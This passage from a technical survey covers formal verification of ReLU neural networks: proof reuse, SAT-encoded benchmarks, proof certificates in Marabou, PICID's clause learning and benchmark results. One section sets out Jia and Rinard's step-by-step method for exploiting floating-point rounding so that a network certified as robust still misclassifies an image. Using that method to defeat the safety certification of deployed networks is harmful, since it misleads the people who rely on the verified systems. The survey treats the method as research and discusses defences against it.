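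The experiments covered quantised versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and versions of eight small digit-recognition networks with 20% of their connections pruned. Every core remained valid in 17.4% of the ACAS Xu proofs, and more than 95% of the cores remained valid in another 76.8%. Pruning invalidated a larger share of the cores, with at least 80% remaining valid in 47.2% of the proofs and at most 20% in 16.7%.

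Reusing the cores made verification 14.1 times faster on average for the quantised networks and 9.2 times faster for the pruned ones. On three of the pruning problems, reuse was much slower than starting again because the old cores led the search in the wrong direction. The baseline was the same simple combination of a SAT solver and linear programming, without the old proof. The comparison is therefore fair, but it gives little indication of how the method compares with faster verifiers, and *MUC-G4* acknowledges that the overall performance may not be satisfactory. The method also needs a completed run on the original network, which is often the difficult part.

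### Boolean formulas disguised as networks

The VNN-COMP benchmark sat_relu is built from Boolean satisfiability problems, which clause learning was originally developed to solve. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random formulas with three literals per clause, half of them satisfiable, and encoded each one as a ReLU network. He did this to check verifiers' results against answers known in advance.

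A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with n inputs in [0, 1], one hidden layer of m + 2n neurons and two outputs. The first output is at least 1 if the formula is true, and the second is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The query is whether some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, which is the case exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses.

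Two hidden neurons per variable are enough to force its value to be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange's proof uses the pair ReLU(1/2 − x) and ReLU(x − 1/2). The second neuron is active exactly when x is above 1/2, so its phase represents the original Boolean variable. A verifier that learns clauses over phases could therefore learn the same clauses as a SAT solver run on the original formula.

NeuralSAT and three other tools solved all 100 instances in 2026, so the benchmark does not show which method is better. The formulas are also small and random, and Bayardo and Schrag found little benefit from learning on hard random formulas. Circuit formulas like the ones GRASP and Chaff handled well would be a better test.

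## Proofs that others can check, 2021 to 2026

For most networks, unlike those in the sat_relu benchmark, nobody knows in advance whether the property holds. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and that researchers have repeatedly found them reporting false properties as proved. SAT solvers reduce this risk by writing a proof that a smaller program checks. Since 2022 a few network verifiers have done the same, and one of them also uses its proofs to learn clauses.

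### Images that break a verified network

Programming mistakes are only part of the problem, because verifiers and networks both compute with rounded numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit the rounding. They trained image classifiers to resist small changes and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses Gurobi. Then they constructed images for which MIPVerify reported that no allowed change could alter the classification, and found an allowed change that did:

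1. Multiply all pixel values of an image by a factor, and search for the factor at which the verifier's answer switches between "robust" and "not robust". Keep an image on the robust side, less than 10⁻⁷ away from a factor that gives "not robust".
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings this image closest to a misclassification.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches, staying inside the allowed region, until the network misclassifies the image.

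A suitable starting image exists for practically any network. The outputs vary continuously with the input, so somewhere between a robust image and a misclassified one, the worst-case margin falls below any given rounding error. The random changes work because rounding errors fluctuate almost unpredictably. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by up to a millionth and saw the outputs jump irregularly, although no ReLU neuron changed phase. The errors also differed across five ways of computing a convolution on CPUs and GPUs, so each needed its own attack.

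The attack can succeed for two reasons. The verifier's rounding may produce a wrong answer about the network as a mathematical function, or the answer may be right about that function but the deployed program computes a slightly different one.

An attacker who also supplies the network has an easier task. Jia and Rinard designed networks whose weights and architectures made CROWN return wrong results. This matters if, for example, a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an outside supplier's network.

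### Counterexamples close to the boundary

VNN-COMP has the same difficulty with SAT answers. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the specified conditions by a small tolerance, but this changes the problem being solved. In the two-neuron network, the largest possible output is −0.5, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2. Suppose the query is whether the output can be at least −0.49995. The correct answer is UNSAT, but this input misses the condition by only 0.00005. With a tolerance of 0.0001 it would be accepted as a counterexample, so SAT and UNSAT could both count as correct.

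For 2026, Ladner and colleagues no longer allow any tolerance on the input. They run the submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and classify the result.

| Input conditions | Output conditions | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| met exactly | met exactly | correct, and UNSAT answers from other tools count as wrong |
| met exactly | missed by at most 0.0001 | full points, but UNSAT answers from other tools stand |
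| not met | any | not a valid counterexample |
| met exactly | missed by more than 0.0001 | not a valid counterexample |

Under these rules, a tool receives 10 points in the example whether it submits x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 or answers UNSAT. The rule prevents a tool from being penalized for a tiny rounding difference, but it does not establish which answer is right.

These checks also apply only to SAT answers. If every tool that answers reports UNSAT incorrectly, the competition has no way to detect the error.

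### A tree of certificates

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou to write proofs of its UNSAT answers, which, as far as they knew, no earlier network verifier could do. The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each inner node records a split on one neuron, with a child for each phase, and each leaf contains a Farkas certificate showing that its case is impossible.

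Marabou represents the linear part of a query as equations with zero on the right-hand side, with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The certificate therefore needs only one multiplier per equation. The checker adds the multiplied equations and computes the largest value the left-hand side of the sum can take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If this value is below zero, the left-hand side can never equal zero, so the case is impossible.

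For the two-neuron network and the query x5 ≥ 0, one split on x4 is enough. Marabou's variables a3 and a4 each equal a neuron's output minus its input, which is never negative, so "x4 active" means a4 ≤ 0.

| Leaf | Combined equation | Largest value of the left-hand side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x4 inactive (x4 ≤ 0) | −x3 + x4 − 1 − x5 = 0 | −1 |
| x4 active (a4 ≤ 0) | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3 − a3 + a4 − x5 = 0 | 1.5 + 1 − 3 = −0.5 |

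To check this proof, a program confirms that the two leaves cover both phases of x4 and recomputes the two sums. It never has to search or solve a linear program.

Real proofs are more complicated because Marabou often tightens bounds thousands of times during the search, and storing a derivation for each step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep one vector of multipliers for each current bound and update it whenever the bound changes. The bound can be derived directly from the original bounds and the splits using this vector, so memory use depends on the numbers of variables and equations, not the number of tightenings.

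Some bounds follow only from the shape of the ReLU function. For example, if x2 ranged over [0, 2], the input of x3 would be at least 0.5, so x3 would be active and a3 ≤ 0. The linear equations prove the bound of 0.5 but not that a3 ≤ 0. The proof tree stores such a conclusion as a *lemma*, with a certificate for the input bound and the name of the ReLU rule that Marabou applied. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

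In tests on ACAS Xu, Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 queries and produced more than 1.46 million leaves. The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries. Isac and colleagues passed each rejected leaf to the SMT solver cvc5, which confirmed in under 20 seconds that the case was impossible. General SMT solvers fail on whole ACAS Xu networks, but a leaf has so few undecided neurons that exact arithmetic becomes practical.

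Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The full overhead is probably higher, because Isac and colleagues had to turn off any of Marabou's bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs.

### Removing unnecessary lemmas

The proofs can be very large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, ACAS Xu proofs contained about 302,000 certificates on average, and many verification runs ran out of memory. Most of the certificates belonged to lemmas that Marabou had derived and stored but that were not used in the final contradictions.

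Finding the useful lemmas resembles conflict analysis in a SAT solver. Starting from a leaf's certificate, the method identifies which bounds enter the sum, looks up the lemma behind each one and repeats the analysis on that lemma's own certificate. Marabou numbers the lemmas in the order it derives them, and the analysis of a lemma may use only earlier ones, which prevents circular arguments. After the search finishes a branch, Marabou deletes the lemmas in it that the analysis did not reach.

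A further step removes lemmas that a contradiction does not require. In the paper's example, the largest value of a leaf's left-hand side is −2, and any negative maximum proves a contradiction. One lemma had lowered the upper bound of a variable with coefficient 1 from 1 to 0. Without that lemma, the maximum is −1, so the lemma is unnecessary. The method removes the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops before the maximum reaches 0. This removes as many lemmas as possible from one certificate, but not necessarily from the whole proof, because another certificate may still depend on them. A variant therefore first tries to remove the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas.

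The table shows the results on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with limits of five hours and 16 GB of memory. Proof sizes and checking times are averages over queries that all versions solved.

| Version | Certificates | Checking time | SAT | UNSAT | Timeouts | Out of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original | 302,021 | 66.4 s | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| unused lemmas removed | 59,231 | 8.7 s | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
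| and smallest effects first | 52,890 | 7.8 s | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |
| and most dependencies first | 53,145 | 8.2 s | 44 | 96 | 20 | 20 |

Removing unused lemmas accounted for most of the reduction, and the simplest version, which did only this, also solved the most queries. The extra steps helped more on some other benchmarks, such as sentence classifiers, where they raised the reduction from 69% to 82%.

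No known method keeps every proof short. If every UNSAT query had a proof of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, and whether the two are equal is a major open question in complexity theory.

### How far to trust the checker

Trust in a proof depends on the program that checks it. Marabou's built-in checker is much simpler than Marabou itself and needs no division, which makes it less sensitive to rounding, but it is C++ code that nobody has formally verified.

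Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, a functional programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new version uses exact arithmetic, and they used Imandra to prove that its test of Farkas certificates is correct. They left the soundness of the whole checker to later work, and a 2025 conference version reported a full proof of certificate correctness. Users still have to trust Imandra and the translation of the network into equations. In the PICID paper, Isac and colleagues point out that the Imandra checker does not support basic optimisations that network verifiers use, which limits verifiers that rely on it to small networks.

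NeuralSAT's proofs, which Duong and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, contain less detail. They record only how the search split the query into cases, and the checker refutes each case by calling a mixed-integer programming solver. This keeps the proofs compact and lets NeuralSAT use fast bounding methods without justifying every bound. But the solver is a large floating-point program, so users have to trust the same kind of software whose mistakes the proof was supposed to expose. A check can still catch errors in NeuralSAT's search, since the solver refutes the cases independently.

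### PICID: learning clauses from certificates

Isac and colleagues suggested in 2022 that certificates could also provide conflict clauses. PICID, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, implements this idea as a DPLL(T) solver in which CaDiCaL searches over the ReLU phases and Marabou is the theory solver. The two communicate through IPASIR-UP, a standard interface for connecting a SAT solver to other reasoning programs. Isac and colleagues know of no other network verifier that uses it. Most IPASIR-UP calls have a counterpart in the interface of Dutertre and de Moura.

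| IPASIR-UP call | What happens in PICID | 2006 counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `notify_assignment` | Marabou receives newly set phases and tightens its bounds | Assert |
| `notify_new_decision_level` | Marabou saves its state | none |
| `notify_backtrack` | Marabou restores an earlier state | Backtrack |
| `cb_propagate` | Marabou returns phases that must hold | Propagate |
| `cb_add_reason_clause_lit` | Marabou explains a phase it returned earlier | explanation from Propagate |
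| `cb_check_found_model` | Marabou tests a complete assignment of phases | Check |
| `cb_add_external_clause_lit` | Marabou returns a conflict clause | explanation of a contradiction |
| `cb_decide` | Marabou suggests the next phase to guess | none |

In the `cb_decide` callback, PICID combines VSIDS scores with Marabou's splitting rule. Marabou explains a propagated phase only when CaDiCaL's conflict analysis reaches it, as in the DPLL(T) engine of Nieuwenhuis and colleagues.

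When Marabou refutes a case, PICID goes through the bounds that enter the certificate's sum. What it does with each bound depends on where the bound came from:

- A bound from the original query adds nothing to the clause.
- A bound from a guessed phase adds the negation of that guess.
- A bound from a lemma leads to the lemma's own certificate, which PICID analyses in the same way after discarding unnecessary lemmas.

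Suppose PICID has guessed that x3 is active and x4 inactive in the two-neuron network, and Marabou returns the certificate from the first leaf of the proof tree above. The sum uses x3 ≥ 0, which holds in both phases, and x4 ≤ 0, which comes from the guess about x4. The clause is therefore (v4), without x3. Planet had to solve extra linear programs to find this clause, whereas PICID gets it from a certificate that Marabou has already produced.

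The clause is sometimes longer than necessary. A contradiction can have several certificates, and PICID uses the one it gets. Its algorithm discards unnecessary lemmas but keeps every guess whose bound appears in the sum, even if the margin is large enough that the contradiction would hold without that bound.

### A complete proof by hand

The PICID paper's example has three inputs i1, i2 and i3 between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and the output o. Neuron j has input bj, output fj and difference aj = fj − bj. The network consists of five equations:

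- e1: i1 − i2 − b1 = 0
- e2: 2i2 + i3 − b2 = 0
- e3: f2 − f1 − o = 0
- e4: f1 − b1 − a1 = 0
- e5: f2 − b2 − a2 = 0

The query is whether the output can be −2 or less. Interval arithmetic would refute this immediately, since f1 is at most 1 and f2 is at least 0, but the example splits on the first neuron to show how a proof works.

If the neuron is active, a1 ≤ 0. The certificate is (1, −1, −1, −1, 1), which means adding e1 and e5 and subtracting the other three equations. All the b and f variables cancel, leaving

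i1 − 3i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o = 0.

The left-hand side is at most 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 − 0 − 2 = −1, so this case is impossible. Of the six bounds in the sum, only a1 ≤ 0 comes from a guess, so PICID learns (¬v1).

If the neuron is inactive, f1 ≤ 0. The certificate is (0, 0, −1, 0, 0), which gives −f2 + f1 + o = 0. The left-hand side is at most −2, so the equation cannot hold, and PICID learns the clause (v1). The two clauses contradict each other, so the answer is UNSAT.

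Marabou also derives a lemma in this example. The input of the second neuron, 2i2 + i3, is never negative, so the neuron is always active and a2 ≤ 0. The active case uses only the lower bound a2 ≥ 0, and the inactive case does not use a2, so PICID leaves the lemma out of the proof.

PICID writes the proof in *Alethe*, a standard format for SMT proofs. An Alethe proof starts with assumptions, here the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints, and every later step states a clause, the rule that justifies it and the earlier steps it uses. The rule for linear arithmetic requires a multiplier for every constraint, including the bounds, but Marabou's certificate lists multipliers only for the equations. PICID takes the missing ones from the combined equation. The coefficient of i2 is −3, for example, so the bound i2 ≥ 0 gets the multiplier 3. Leaving out the lemma, the main steps are:

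| Step | Derived clause | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ¬(a1 ≤ 0) | linear arithmetic, from the five equations and five bounds |
| 2 | ¬(b1 ≥ 0) | step 1, because an active neuron has a1 ≤ 0 |
| 3 | ¬(f1 ≤ 0) | linear arithmetic, from e3 and two bounds |
| 4 | b1 ≥ 0 | step 3, because an inactive neuron has f1 ≤ 0 |
| 5 | empty clause | resolution of steps 2 and 4 |

In longer proofs, CaDiCaL outputs the Boolean steps as LRAT lines, which PICID converts into resolution steps. Carcara, an independent program, checks the finished file. It uses exact arithmetic and is far smaller than PICID, although nobody has formally verified it either. A user who wants more certainty can reconstruct Alethe proofs in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL.

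Marabou still searches in floating-point arithmetic, so a certificate can be wrong. PICID tests each certificate before writing it. If the test fails, PICID writes the clause with the rule `hole`, which marks the step as unproved and leaves the case to a more precise solver.

### What PICID proved

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that also writes Alethe proofs but does not learn clauses. The time limit per query was 90 minutes on ACAS Xu and the MNIST_FC digit-recognition networks, and 30 minutes on the other two benchmarks. The networks in CERSYVE serve as safety certificates for control systems. A parallel version of PICID splits a query into subqueries and distributes them over 16 cores.

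| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou: UNSAT, SAT | PICID: UNSAT, SAT | Parallel PICID: UNSAT, SAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82, 40 | 95, 42 | 110, 45 |
| CERSYVE | 20 | 7, 10 | 8, 10 | 10, 10 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 202, 578 | 246, 620 | 263, 632 |
| MNIST_FC | 540 | 165, 36 | 209, 25 | 215, 54 |

PICID returned more UNSAT answers on every benchmark but found fewer counterexamples than Marabou on MNIST_FC.

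These numbers do not isolate the effect of clause learning, because PICID also removes unnecessary lemmas and chooses its splits differently. In the earlier experiment, which had a longer time limit and less memory, removing lemmas alone raised Marabou's UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu from 82 to 107. The running times are better evidence. On the ACAS Xu queries that every tool answered UNSAT, PICID took 226 seconds on average, compared with 522 for Marabou with Alethe proofs and 366 for Marabou with its own, simpler proof format. Removing lemmas had made Marabou slightly slower on ACAS Xu, so the learned clauses or the new splitting rule probably account for much of the speedup. Running PICID with learning turned off would help to separate their effects.

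NeuralSAT was much faster at verification, as expected from its bounding methods, but its proofs were harder to check. The table compares the UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu. "Unfinished" means the checker ran out of time or memory. The checking times are averages over the queries that all the tools solved.

| Tool | UNSAT answers | Proofs accepted | Proofs with gaps | Unfinished | No proof written | Checking time |
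| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marabou with Alethe | 82 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 395 s |
| PICID | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 114 s |
| Parallel PICID | 110 | 98 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 288 s |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 | 0 | 22 | 55 | 731 s |

NeuralSAT gave 40 more UNSAT answers than single-threaded PICID but had 36 fewer checked proofs. Parallel PICID's proofs took longer to check than single-threaded PICID's, possibly because the parallel workers do not share clauses and may prove the same fact several times.

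Across all four benchmarks, single-threaded PICID wrote 504 proofs, of which Carcara accepted 500 (99.2%). Two others had gaps, and Carcara rejected the remaining two as invalid. One of the proofs with a gap was for a CERSYVE query on which PICID wrongly reported UNSAT, although Marabou had found a counterexample. The gap showed where in the search the error could have occurred, whereas the UNSAT answer alone would have given no sign of an error.

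### What the proofs leave out

Before the search begins, Marabou's preprocessing converts the network and the property into equations and bounds and simplifies them. Neither Marabou nor PICID produces a proof for this stage. If preprocessing introduces an error, the checker can accept a valid proof about the wrong query. Sometimes preprocessing solves the query by itself, and then there is no proof to check. This happened in 54 of single-threaded PICID's 558 UNSAT answers, so about 90% of its UNSAT answers had a fully checked proof.

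Producing proofs also limits which methods a verifier can use. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou's proof mode supports only some of its features, and PICID does not use the linear bound propagation that makes the leading verifiers fast. Those bounds are hard to certify because each line that replaces a ReLU depends on the range of the neuron's input, and the proof would have to justify all these ranges layer by layer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a first way to produce proofs for another fast technique, in which a verifier replaces the network with a simpler one that covers all its behaviour. The Rocq-NN-Roll prover of 2026 takes a different approach, in which the verifier itself is verified, but according to Isac and colleagues it can handle only networks with a few neurons.

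Even a complete proof in exact arithmetic does not cover the rounding in the deployed program. In the attack by Jia and Rinard, the margin in real arithmetic can be positive but smaller than the rounding error, so the program can misclassify an image even though the proof is correct. A verifier could require a margin larger than any rounding error in the deployed program, but this needs a reliable bound on that error for the specific software and hardware. Jia and Rinard also suggest quantised networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic.
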